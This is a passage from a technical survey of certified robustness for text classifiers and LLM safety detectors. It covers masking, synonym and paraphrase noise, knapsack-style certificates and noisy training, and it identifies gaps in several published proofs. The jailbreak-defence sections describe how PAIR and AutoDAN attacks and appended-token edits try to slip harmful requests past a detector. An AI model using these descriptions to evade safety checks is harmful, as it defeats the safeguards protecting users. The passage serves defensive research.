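*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses two smaller networks instead of one large one. It masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input text, and a BERT model fills the gaps. A second BERT model, trained on ordinary labelled texts, classifies the results. Gietz and Kalita train the first model on texts from the same data set as the test texts, so that the words it fills in bring an attacked text closer to those the classifier was trained on.

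The defender can combine the 11 answers in three ways, by averaging the classifier's scores, reporting the share of votes for each class, or reporting only the winning class. The table gives accuracy on AG News when the attack can see each kind of output. Without a defence, accuracy was 37.1% under DeepWordBug and 16.5% under TextFooler.

| What the attack sees | Accuracy under DeepWordBug (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
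|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 68.9 | 53.5 |
| Vote shares | 79.2 | 69.3 |
| Winner only | 87.8 | 84.0 |

Accuracy on unattacked stories was about 96% in every case. All three rows use the same masking and filler, so the 30-point gap under TextFooler comes from how much the output reveals to the attack. The same effect complicated the comparison of RanMASK with SAFER. The first row is the fairest measure of what rewriting adds, and it is still a large improvement over no defence.

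MaskPure meets the condition on rewriters because its filler sees only the masked text. Gietz and Kalita assume in their proof that the filler is deterministic, but by the argument above, they don't need this assumption. They also follow RanMASK in setting β to the vote share p, which is unsafe.

On AG News they report a median certified radius of one word at masking rates from 10% to 50%, and two words at 60% and 70%. These medians appear to be one too high, like RanMASK's, because no vote can certify a change at a masking rate of 50% or less. Gietz and Kalita see a gain in efficiency because MaskPure reaches its highest radius at a lower masking rate than RanMASK, but at 60% and 70% RanMASK's reported medians are the same. (RanMASK had the stronger base classifier, RoBERTa.)

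### CluCERT: synonyms instead of guesses

Self-denoising uses a large model to rewrite every copy, which is slow, and it doesn't check whether the rewritten copies still mean the same thing. *CluCERT* tries to solve both problems.

It first shortens the text. A language model sorts the words into four levels of importance under several differently worded prompts, and the program combines the answers and keeps a fixed number of top-ranked words. All later steps use only this shortened text, and the certified radius counts changes to its words.

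The program then masks a random selection of the remaining words and, without calling a language model, fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. The synonyms come mainly from WordNet, with others from nearest neighbours in a vector space and from specialist word lists.

A filter then discards copies whose meaning has changed. In the theoretical part, the filter turns each copy into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters and keeps only the largest cluster. In the experiments, it drops copies whose similarity to the original text is below a threshold. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

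The tests used 2,000 texts from each data set and 1,000 copies per text. Besides SST-2 and AG News, they included GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems in which the "label" is the numerical answer. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. The two older methods also used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
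| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words, and CluCERT keeps most of its lead over self-denoising without it. CluCERT also generated 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising, mainly because looking up a synonym takes much less time than generating one with a language model.

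### A gap in CluCERT's proof

The synonym lookup that makes CluCERT fast also invalidates its certificate. When a mask hides every word the attacker has changed, the visible words are the same in the original and attacked texts. The proof relies on the filled texts then being the same too. This step fails because CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, including those the attacker changed, rather than using the visible words alone.

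A two-word example shows the error. Suppose an attacker changes "Very funny" to "Very dull". Each copy keeps one word and replaces the other, and the filler knows one synonym for each word: "really" for "very", "amusing" for "funny" and "boring" for "dull". The original yields "Very amusing" and "Really funny", while the edited text yields "Very boring" and "Really dull". When "Very" is visible and the other word is hidden, the proof treats the two filled texts as identical, although one is "Very amusing" and the other is "Very boring". Under the theorem, the share of positive copies can change by at most one half, but here it falls from 1 to 0.

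In a longer text, the same error leads to a false certificate. "This film, which we saw on Sunday evening, was funny" has ten words. Suppose the noise keeps one of them and replaces the other nine with synonyms. Every copy contains "funny" or "amusing", so a sensible classifier labels them all positive. For one changed word, Δ is 0.1, and the lead of 1 exceeds the required 0.2. The formula certifies up to four changed words, but replacing just "funny" with "dull" makes every copy negative.

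The arithmetic problems give an independent reason to doubt the radii. The certificate is supposed to cover any replacement of words, including numbers, up to the permitted count. If "two" becomes "three" in "Anna has five apples and buys two more", the right answer changes from seven to eight. As with "This film was not funny", a smoothed model that gets both versions right can't have a valid certificate for a one-word change. An average radius of 1.16 therefore can't be both valid and a sign of good arithmetic.

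One repair is to count shared candidates, as SAFER does, but the certificate would then cover only listed synonyms. Another is to fill the gaps using only the visible words, which would satisfy the condition on rewriters and is consistent with CluCERT's general description. However, a language model would again have to generate the replacements, and most of the speed-up would be lost.

### The filter, the word selection and the stability factor

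In the experiments, CluCERT's filter compares each copy with the submitted text, so it may keep a copy when the original is submitted but discard the same copy when the edited text is submitted. Even a filter with a fixed list of acceptable copies would need a new proof, because discarding copies gives each remaining copy a larger share of the vote. If an attack can alter one tenth of all copies and the filter keeps only one fifth, the altered copies could make up half of those that vote. Yet the program's formula combines the vote share after filtering with the Δ from before filtering.

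Choosing the largest cluster doesn't avoid this, because whether a copy survives depends on which other copies the program drew. The votes are therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the Clopper–Pearson bound.

A further theorem in *CluCERT* states that clustering always enlarges the radius if it raises the correct class's vote share by some amount ε and lowers every other class's share by the same amount. The paper assumes that clustering has this effect. Even if it does, the radius may not grow, because the proof's formula rounds the gain down to a whole number of words. For a text of 20 words with four kept and ε = 0.01, the gain can be about 0.05 words, which rounds down to zero.

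The attacker can also exploit the initial word selection. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text. Suppose the program keeps three words of "A B C D E", namely A, C and E. The attacker replaces B with B′, a word that ranks high enough to push E out of the top three. The shortened text changes from "A C E" to "A B′ C", so one edit changes two of its three positions. The attacker can also manipulate the model that ranks the words, and the proof doesn't limit how much a single edit can change its ranking.

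The certificate multiplies Δ by a stability factor γ. *CluCERT* defines γ as the highest probability that the label changes, over all permitted edits and masks that leave a changed word visible, so the only safe value for an unknown classifier is 1. The program instead uses the vote share p, as RanMASK does for β. This assumes that the prediction is independent of whether a changed word is visible.

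CluCERT still works as an ordinary defence. On AG News, with Vicuna as the classifier, TextBugger attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK. On SST-2 the rates were 41.3%, 44.6% and 52.3%. Removing CluCERT's word selection raised its SST-2 rate to 45.5%, slightly worse than self-denoising.

### Whole-sentence paraphrases as noise

A defender could also drop the masks and let a language model reword the whole text. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) do this with chatbot prompts in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. The attacks are *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a chatbot answer a request it should refuse, so the two labels are "refuses" and "answers".

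The scheme rewrites the prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network assigns each way a probability based on the prompt. For every copy, the defender draws one at random using these probabilities and has the language model carry it out, which adds randomness because the model samples its words. The chatbot responds to each copy, a judge model classifies each response as a refusal or not, and the user receives a random response from the majority group. Training rewarded the small network when attacks ended in refusals and harmless instructions got correct answers.

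The table shows results for Vicuna when attackers could test their prompts against the defended system. PAIR uses a second language model to reword a request until the target answers it, and AutoDAN improves hand-written attack prompts through a process modelled on evolution. The last column shows what share of the requirements in harmless instructions the chatbot met.

| Rewriting | PAIR success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | Harmless instructions followed (%) |
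|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 90 | 46.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 64 | 66 | 40.7 |
| Summaries only | 38 | 46 | 29.1 |
| Chosen by the network | 34 | 42 | 44.2 |

Paraphrases, which stay close to the content of the prompt, protected the chatbot much less than summaries did. A summary can leave out the fictional story that persuades the chatbot to answer, but it may also leave out what a harmless user asked for. The network largely avoids this problem by favouring summaries and reformatting for attacks, and light corrections for harmless prompts.

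These results are two and a half years old, and the protection hasn't held in every newer setting. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested semantic smoothing on six more recent open models and found no average benefit against fluent attack prompts, which succeeded 16.0% of the time with the defence and 13.3% without it.

Ji and colleagues offer no certificate. Their rewriter reads the entire submitted prompt, so the condition that protects self-denoising doesn't apply. By the overlap argument, a certificate would have to bound D between the paraphrases of the original prompt and those of the edited one, and nobody has such a bound.

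One can at least estimate the overlap for two given prompts x and x′ if the language model's probabilities are available. The overlap is the average, over random paraphrases z of x, of the smaller of 1 and P(z | x′)/P(z | x). But the probability of a paraphrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences add up in a long one. If an edit makes each of 100 words 5% less likely, the whole paraphrase becomes about 170 times less likely. The overlap could therefore be tiny even for two prompts with the same meaning. It would be large only if the rewriter reduced different wordings to the same few sentences.

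The worst case over all permitted prompts is even harder. For masking, it depends only on the number of changes, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* explains that the same is true of replacement by uniformly random tokens. For paraphrases, it depends on the exact wording and on how that wording affects the language model's output. The network that chooses the kind of rewriting also takes the prompt as input, so an edit can change that choice. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls finding a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" an open problem.

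A defender who wants both paraphrases and a certificate can mask the prompt first and pass only the remaining words to the paraphraser. The certificate would then be RanMASK's, which covers changes to a few words rather than every rewording with the same meaning.

### Why blur and rotation are easier

Image classifiers face a similar problem, since blurring a photograph can change every pixel without changing what it shows. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, solve it for changes that *compose*, meaning that applying the change twice amounts to applying it once with a different setting. In symbols, if φ(x, α) is the image x changed by the amount α, then for every α and β there is a γ such that

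φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

Gaussian blur has this property. Blurring an image twice, with squared widths α and β, is the same as blurring it once with squared width α + β. Suppose the attacker blurs the image by α and the defender then adds a random blur ε. The defender classifies the original image blurred by α + ε, instead of by ε as it would without the attack. The overlap is then between the distributions of two single numbers, ε and α + ε, so it doesn't depend on the content of the image.

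For instance, if ε follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the overlap is e^(−α/μ). An attack one tenth as strong as the average noise leaves an overlap of 0.905, so any lead above 0.19 is safe. The same calculation applies to every photograph and every weaker blur.

Rotations of digital images don't compose exactly. Turning a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30, because each turn has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Li and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the pixels, certify the image at many sampled angles, and prove a limit on how much it can change between them. On ImageNet they certified 30.4% accuracy against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

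For effects with no convenient formula, such as zoom blur, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to imitate the effect. The network turns the image and the strength of the effect into two vectors and adds them together. With extra noise added at that point, the imitation is close enough to a composable change to allow a certificate, provided that its errors are small.

These methods work because a few numbers describe everything the attacker can do, but no such numbers describe the ways to reword a sentence. Paraphrasing a sentence twice may still give a paraphrase of the original, but it doesn't produce each sentence with the same probability as paraphrasing once, and the meaning can drift further each time. SAFER's complete synonym groups are an exception, because a swap within a group followed by the noise gives the same distribution as the noise alone.

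## Random token noise in front of a safety detector

Nobody can yet certify a vote over paraphrased prompts, but simpler noise allows a certificate if the system only has to decide whether a request is harmful. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate such certificates for a *safety detector*, a language model that reads a request and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The noise hides or replaces random *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. The threat set contains every request of the same length that differs from the original in at most d tokens, so the certificate doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

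In the base classifier, a model called a *purifier* first repairs the noisy copy, and the detector then labels the result. The certificate still holds after this repair because the purifier receives only the noisy copy, as in self-denoising. In most of the experiments the purifier is a diffusion language model, which learns to reverse this kind of random damage. The detector is an ordinary chatbot instructed to judge the request instead of answering it, and to say "safe" in unclear cases.

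The attacker wants a harmful request to pass as safe, so the detector needs protection only against that error. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies of the original request that the detector labels unsafe. The smoothed classifier g flags the request if p_A is at least a threshold τ, which the defender can set far below one half. The certificate holds if p_adv, the lowest share that any permitted edit could produce, is still at least τ.

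### The certificate as a knapsack problem

The defender can estimate p_A but doesn't know how the detector labels every possible copy. In the worst case, the detector labels as unsafe only copies that are common under the original request and rare under the edited one. Chen and colleagues treat finding this case as a *fractional knapsack problem*. Each possible copy z is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text x and whose value is its probability under the edited text x′. The task is to fill the knapsack to a weight of exactly p_A with the lowest possible total value, and items can be divided.

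The total value is lowest when the copies are taken in increasing order of the ratio P(z | x′)/P(z | x), because exchanging an included copy for an equal weight of an omitted copy with a lower ratio would reduce the total. This minimum total value is p_adv.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the attacker changes one token of the request. The noise keeps each token with probability 0.6 and turns it into each of the other four with probability 0.1. Only the changed position matters, because the noise affects every other position the same way in both texts.

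| Token in the copy at the changed position | Probability under the original | Probability under the edited text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| One of the three uninvolved tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

If p_A is 0.95, the knapsack takes the first two rows and half of the third. The total value is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the detector classifies at least 70% of the edited request's copies as unsafe. The overlap argument would guarantee only 45%, since D is 0.5.

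This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson argument, and Chen and colleagues derive Cohen and colleagues' result for Gaussian noise from it. As with SAFER's bound, no method can guarantee more from the observed share alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that p_adv never falls when p_A rises, so the defender can safely replace p_A with a lower confidence bound.

### Masking and random replacement

The first kind of noise masks each token independently with probability β. With probability β^d it hides all d changed tokens, which gives a copy with a ratio of 1. All other copies of the original have a ratio of 0 because, as in RanMASK, the edited text can't produce them. They have a total weight of 1 − β^d and go into the knapsack first, at no value. What remains is

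p_adv = p_A − (1 − β^d), or 0 if this is negative.

The ratios in SAFER and RanMASK are also either 0 or 1, and in all three cases the knapsack gives the same result as the overlap argument. Solving for d gives the certified radius

R = log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β, rounded down.

If β is 0.1 and τ is tiny, one edit requires a p_A just over 0.9, two edits just over 0.99 and three just over 0.999.

The second kind of noise replaces each token with probability β by another token from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each of the other V − 1 has the probability α = β/(V − 1). For a given copy, let i be the number of changed positions at which it differs from the original, and j the number at which it differs from the edited text. All copies with the same i and j have the ratio (α/(1 − β))^(j−i), and their total weight is

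C(d, i) · C(i, d−j) · (V−2)^(i+j−d) · α^i · (1−β)^(d−i).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the i positions that differ from the original. The second counts the ways to place the attacker's tokens among them, and the third counts the ways to fill the rest with uninvolved tokens. The knapsack therefore only has to sort a few groups instead of every possible text. As with masking, the groups depend only on d, not on which tokens the attacker changed.

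For the same p_A, β and τ, random replacement certifies at least as many edits as masking if β ≤ 1 − 1/V, which means a token is at least as likely to stay as to turn into any particular other token. Chen and colleagues prove this by converting a masked copy into a randomly replaced one. They fill each mask with a random token and occasionally replace a visible token too, to get the proportions right. The conversion doesn't require the original text, so it can serve as the first stage of a detector for masked copies. Every combination of p_A and p_adv possible with random replacement is therefore also possible with masking, so the worst case under masking is at least as bad.

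In the five-token example, masking with β = 0.4 guarantees a share of 0.35, half of what random replacement guarantees. Random replacement does better because it sometimes puts the attacker's token into a copy of the original, or the original token into a copy of the edited text. As the vocabulary grows, these coincidences become rarer and the two certificates converge. With the 50,257-token vocabulary used in the experiments, each coincidence has a probability of about 8 in a million, and random replacement's guarantee drops to 0.35001.

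At this vocabulary size the advantage rarely matters. Chen and colleagues compare the two radii at six values of p_A and two noise levels. The radii differ in one of the twelve cases, where p_A is 0.93754 and masking just misses the threshold for a second edit.

Random replacement has one odd property. If the detector called every possible copy unsafe, so that p_A was exactly 1, the certificate would cover any number of edits, because this noise can turn any text into any other of the same length. But such a detector would also call every harmless request of that length unsafe. (No finite number of votes can prove that p_A is exactly 1.)

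### How many edits the harmful meaning survives

Chen and colleagues also formalise label consistency. K is the smallest number of tokens that must be removed to make a request harmless. In "Which poison would kill a dog?", "poison" and "kill" each suggest harm on their own, and nothing else does, so K is 2. An attacker who replaces all K tokens with harmless ones changes the true label, so the label consistency of the threat set can hold for at most K − 1 edits.

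It may fail earlier, because the attacker can choose a replacement that reverses the meaning. A dog owner with rats could reasonably ask "Which poison would spare a dog?", which differs from the harmful request by one word. Chen and colleagues' example for K = 2 has a related problem. The request they describe is unsafe only if it contains both a harmful action and a target, so removing either one would make it safe, and K would be 1.

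A second limit concerns the label consistency of the noise. With probability β^K, the noise hides all K words. If the detector calls all those copies safe, as it should, then

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

For K = 2 and β = 0.25, the noise hides both words in one copy out of 16, so p_A is at most 0.9375. With masking, the lower bound on p_adv after one edit is at most 0.9375 − 0.75 = 0.1875, which allows a certificate at any threshold up to that value. After two edits the bound is 0.9375 − 0.9375 = 0, which rules out a certificate at any positive threshold. Random replacement with the 50,257-token vocabulary gives a bound of about 0.00001 for two edits, which is also below the threshold used in the experiments.

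The same cancellation happens for every K. With masking, a detector that labels a copy safe whenever all K harmful words are masked cannot get a certificate for K edits. So if a detector does get a masking certificate for K or more edits, it must still label some copies unsafe after every harmful word has been masked.

### Certificates that outlast the label

The limit of K − 1 applies to the true label. It applies to the certificate only under the *agreement condition*, which requires that every edited text g flags really is harmful. A detector that calls everything unsafe violates this condition and has an unlimited certified radius.

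Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with β = 0.1 and a million noisy copies of each. They estimated K for every request themselves, without a second annotator, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The table gives the average certified radius in tokens at 99% confidence per request.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
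| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Random replacement does not consistently outperform masking here. The theorem compares the two kinds of noise at the same p_A, but the purifier has a harder task under random replacement because it has to infer which tokens are wrong, while masks mark the missing tokens.

The best average radius, 2.02 with GPT-4o as the detector, is close to the annotated limit of 2.12, so there is little room to increase it while keeping the labels valid. Some existing certificates may already extend too far, because K − 1 can be too high and individual requests can exceed the limit even when the average is below it.

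When Chen and colleagues used a different purifier, GPT-4o, to fill the masks and Llama-3 as the detector, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, so even the average is over the limit. At least one request must then have a certificate for K or more edits. If the annotations are right, that certificate covers an edited request that is no longer harmful and proves that g still flags it.

The likely cause is that GPT-4o guesses a harmful request from the context. Its instructions are to restore the text even if the request is harmful, and the worked example is a request about making a bomb. Given "Which [MASK] would [MASK] a dog?", it might fill in "poison" and "kill". The harmless question "Which shampoo would suit a dog?" produces the same masked copy one time in a hundred at β = 0.1. At the very low threshold in these experiments, g would flag the question if GPT-4o made the harmful guess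 in just one in 200 such copies.

Certificates against added text have the same weakness, because a few added words can change what a request means. Many attacks append tokens to an unchanged request. To certify against these, Chen and colleagues add padding at the end and apply the noise only after the tenth token. With Llama-3 and masking, the average radius in that region is 6.57 tokens at β = 0.25 and 12.35 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the noise erases the whole region, so the radius is unlimited. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bomb-making request followed by "Do not answer this", which a reader might reasonably consider harmless. A detector with an unlimited radius gives the same result with or without that added sentence.

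### A threshold of one in 22,000

All these radii depend on a threshold of τ = 0.000046, so g flags a request if about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot tasks. If none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt looks unsafe, the true share of unsafe-looking copies is below 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) = 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They point out that because they set the threshold on these prompts, their result on them doesn't give the rate of false alarms on new prompts.

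Raising the threshold quickly reduces the radius. The table gives averages over three detectors (Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o) at β = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | 0.000046 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Random replacement | 1.63 | 1.37 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The zeros at τ = 0.1 result from the noise level, so a better detector would give the same zeros. At β = 0.1, masking hides a single changed token in only a tenth of the copies, so the guaranteed p_adv can't exceed 0.1 even if all the votes agree. A majority vote (τ = 0.5) would need a β above one half, as RanMASK does. That is too much noise for short requests. For Llama-3 with masking, the average radius falls from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5, even with the very low threshold.

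The low threshold also means that using the guarantee takes a lot of computation. An edited request inside the certified radius may look unsafe in as few as one copy in 22,000. A defender who checks 1,000 copies is guaranteed only a 4.5% chance of seeing an unsafe verdict, and would need to check about 65,000 to guarantee a 95% chance. Computing the full set of certificates took Chen and colleagues about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs.

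*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* uses the same threshold for a detector that classifies a text and an image together. The average text radius is 1.02 tokens with noise on the text alone and 0.33 tokens with noise on both.

### Longer requests and noise that depends on the input

A longer request may be easier to protect because it can contain more evidence of harm. To test this with Llama-3 as the detector, Chen and colleagues repeated each AdvBench request up to five times and multiplied K by the number of repetitions. The last row of the table shows the largest radius that random replacement at β = 0.25 could certify if p_A reached its cap of 1 − β^K.

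| | Once | Twice | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, β = 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.70 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| Masking, β = 0.25 | 1.44 | 4.20 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Replacement, β = 0.1 | 1.54 | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| Replacement, β = 0.25 | 1.06 | 3.26 | 5.34 | 6.62 |
| K − 1 | 2.12 | 5.24 | 8.36 | 14.60 |
| Radius at the cap | 2.10 | 4.54 | 6.16 | 7.96 |

The gap between the last two rows grows from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens. Chen and colleagues say this happens because the longer the request, the more likely the noise is to remove the information needed to recognise the harm. This doesn't fit the experiment, because when a request repeats its harmful words, the noise is less likely to hide all of them, and the cap on p_A rises from 0.984 for K = 3 to 0.999999999 for K = 15.

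The radii level off because the overlap β^d shrinks with every edit and eventually falls below the threshold. Even if all one million votes agree, the certificate covers at most four edits at β = 0.1 and seven at β = 0.25, whatever the length of the request. After five repetitions, the average radii for masking are 3.88 and 6.84, so nearly every request has reached the maximum.

More noise would raise the ceiling, but it would also hide too much of a short request. With masking, β = 0.1 gives a larger radius than β = 0.25 for a single request, but a smaller one for every repeated request. This supports making the noise depend on the input. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that uniform noise hides the words that carry the harmful meaning as often as it hides filler. Noise that mostly left words like "poison" and "kill" visible would give the detector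 more evidence, but they describe certifying such noise as an open problem.

When the noise depends on the input, an attacker who edits the input may also change the noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some earlier input-dependent schemes may be unsound because the usual proof assumes the same noise for the original and edited inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the Gaussian certificate remains valid if the noise level differs between inputs but stays constant throughout the certified region. In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues let the noise change inside the region, but only with the length of the text. Neither result covers noise based on the importance of each word. Replacing "poison" with "shampoo" changes the word's importance, so the defender would have to prove how far any permitted edit can shift the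 noise.

A 2026 scheme by Cheng and colleagues always keeps the fixed parts of a chatbot's input, such as the provider's instructions, and masks only tokens from the user's request. The attacker can't edit the fixed parts, so the original and the edited request get the same pattern of noise. But every token in the request is equally likely to be masked, whether it is "poison" or "a".

Cheng and colleagues also report impossible radii, averaging more than 14 tokens under each of three attacks with 70% of the user's tokens visible. At that rate the noise hides a single changed token in only 30% of the copies, so a majority vote can't certify even one edit. Even their faulty condition would allow at most seven edits with their 100,000 votes per request.

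## Training the base classifier on its own noise

The certificates described so far treat the base classifier f as fixed and require a large enough lead in its votes. Whether f produces that lead depends mostly on training. The usual method is to draw a batch of labelled texts, make a randomly perturbed copy of each, give the copy the original's label, and adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its loss on the copies.

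Ye et al. and Zeng et al. alter each batch afresh, so the network trains on a different version of a text each time. The algorithm printed in *Text-CRS* alters the whole training set once and then trains on the result, which is riskier because the network can memorise a fixed copy together with a wrong label. None of these schemes mixes in unaltered texts, which f rarely or never receives in the vote.

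They also differ in how much of the network they train. With BERT, Ye and colleagues train only the top layer, while *Text-CRS* trains everything except the layer that turns words into vectors. Ye and colleagues still reach their certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, so BERT's existing features must be fairly robust to synonym noise.

Training usually takes longer with noise. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, RoBERTa needed 30 passes through the IMDB training set without noise, 60 with masking and 65 with deletion. Training took about 2.2 hours without noise, 5.7 hours with masking and only 2.3 hours with deletion, because deletion shortens the texts.

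### What a copied label teaches

The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the training data. Suppose the same altered text z turns up many times, and a share s of its copied labels are positive. If the network gives "positive" the probability q, its average loss on z is

−s · ln q − (1 − s) · ln(1 − q).

The expected training loss is smallest when q, the network's predicted label probabilities for an altered text, equals s, the frequencies with which each label occurs with that text. A network with enough data and capacity therefore learns these frequencies.

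For example, deleting the last word turns both "This film was funny" and "This film was dull" into "This film was". If 60% of the training copies with this shortened text come from positive reviews, the network learns a probability of 0.6 for the positive label. In the vote, f outputs only one label per copy, so it classifies every such copy as positive, including those from negative reviews.

How far the certified radius falls depends on how many copies behave like this. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, with CERT-ED's noise set to a deletion rate of 95%. Deleting "not" can make a copy look exactly like a copy of a review with the opposite label. If this happens to 10% of each review's copies, 90% of the copies that look positive come from positive reviews, and f learns to give them a 0.9 probability of being positive. Because f then labels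 each copy by its appearance, a positive review gets 90% of the votes for its correct label, which certifies nine edits. If 40% of the copies change in this way, f still labels them by appearance, but the correct label gets only 60% of the votes and the radius falls to two edits.

| Copies that change sides | Correct votes | Certified edits | Certified edits if f also misreads one copy in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
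| 0% | 100% | 13 | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 7 |
| 40% | 60% | 2 | 1 |

Relabelling every training copy according to how it reads would not change the third column, because f would give the same answers with higher confidence. The copies that the noise moved to the other class would still vote for the wrong label, and only different noise would fix that.

Correct labels could still help in practice, because real training data are limited. When 40% of the labels contradict the text, the network has a weak signal to learn from and will make more mistakes of its own, as in the last column.

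Wrong labels do more damage if the defender averages f's probabilities instead of counting votes. In the 40% case, a positive review's average score is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, too low to certify a single edit.

Other copies have no useful words left and suggest neither label, so the network can only predict whichever label is more common among such copies. Suppose that label is "negative" and 40% of all copies are of this kind. Negative reviews then keep a radius of 13, while for positive reviews, 60% of the votes are correct and the radius is two. Once more than half of the copies are uninformative, g classifies every review as negative.

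### Lost labels and failed training

At a deletion rate of 99%, CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News was 25.05%, about what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer when there are four equally common topics. An average story has 38 words, so 68% of its copies are completely empty. However it is trained, the base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label. More than half the copies are empty for every story of up to 68 words, so the smoothed classifier g must return that label for all of them.

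| Accuracy (%) | No noise | 50% deleted | 80% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.84 | 94.76 | 93.33 | 87.75 | 25.05 |
| IMDB | 93.47 | 94.34 | 89.60 | 85.58 | 68.02 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02 | 98.19 | 97.81 | 97.81 | 84.19 |
| LUN | 99.16 | 99.29 | 98.85 | 96.11 | 86.89 |
| SatNews | 94.22 | 94.97 | 95.60 | 92.07 | 85.81 |

RanMASK's result on IMDB looks similar but has a different cause. When Huang and colleagues masked 95% of the words, accuracy was exactly 50.00%, so the classifier had presumably learned to give every review the same label. CERT-ED, which deletes words instead of masking them, reached 85.58% at the same rate with the same network and training settings. Both schemes leave about 12 words of an average review, and a masked copy contains at least as much information as the corresponding deleted one, since removing the masks produces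 the deleted copy. The masked reviews therefore contained enough information to predict the label, but the network failed to learn from it.

A defender could probably fix this by dropping the masks before classification. RanMASK's certificate would still hold, because dropping them uses only the masked copy. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar failure on SST-2 at 90% masking, which they attribute to the masks hiding sentiment words. That explanation is plausible for short sentences, but the IMDB result shows that low accuracy alone doesn't establish it.

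The table also shows that moderate noise can improve accuracy on unaltered texts. Accuracy rises on four of the five data sets when half the words are deleted, and on SatNews it is still 1.4 points higher with 80% deletion than with no noise. Zeng and colleagues found a gain of about 1.5 points on IMDB with 30% masking. They suggest that masking stops the network from relying on words that have little to do with the label.

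These gains combine the effects of training on noise and of voting over many copies. Running the same vote with a base classifier trained only on clean text would separate the two. The SAFER and CERT-ED papers both state that training on the noise improves the results, but neither they nor the RanMASK paper report figures for this comparison. The best direct evidence still comes from images, where Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy drops when the noise in training differs from the noise in the vote.

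### The Text-CRS training tools

Ordinary training makes little progress at high levels of Gaussian noise. The first tool in *Text-CRS* is to train on weak noise (σ = 0.1) before training on the strong noise. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB at σ = 1.5 from 50% to 84%.

A rough calculation suggests why the first stage helps. If two word vectors are a distance d apart and the noise along the line between them has standard deviation σ, even the best rule for telling the two words apart is wrong with probability Φ(−d/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In BERT's vector space, about half of a word's five nearest neighbours lie within a distance of 2. At that distance, the error is practically zero for σ = 0.1 and 25% for σ = 1.5.

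In the first stage, the network can still identify nearly every word and can learn which ones matter for the label. In the second stage, individual words are unreliable, but the network has already learned which ones matter and only has to learn to combine weak evidence from many of them. A network that starts with the strong noise has to learn both at once.

The second tool is an encoder-decoder, a small network meant to reconstruct the clean vectors from the noisy ones before classification. For the LSTM, whose word vectors have 300 numbers each, it raised average accuracy by 10%. The certificate still holds because the encoder-decoder's only input is the noisy copy.

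The third tool changes the mean of the noise. The average word vector is not zero, so *Text-CRS* centres the noise on that average instead of on zero. This adds the same known vector to every word of every copy, so it changes neither the information about the label nor the distance between an original and an attacked text. Any benefit must come from making the network easier to train.

The paper uses these tools only for insertion. The networks it tests on substitution, reordering and deletion were trained on noisy copies in the ordinary way, so those results might still improve.

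### Augmentation without a vote

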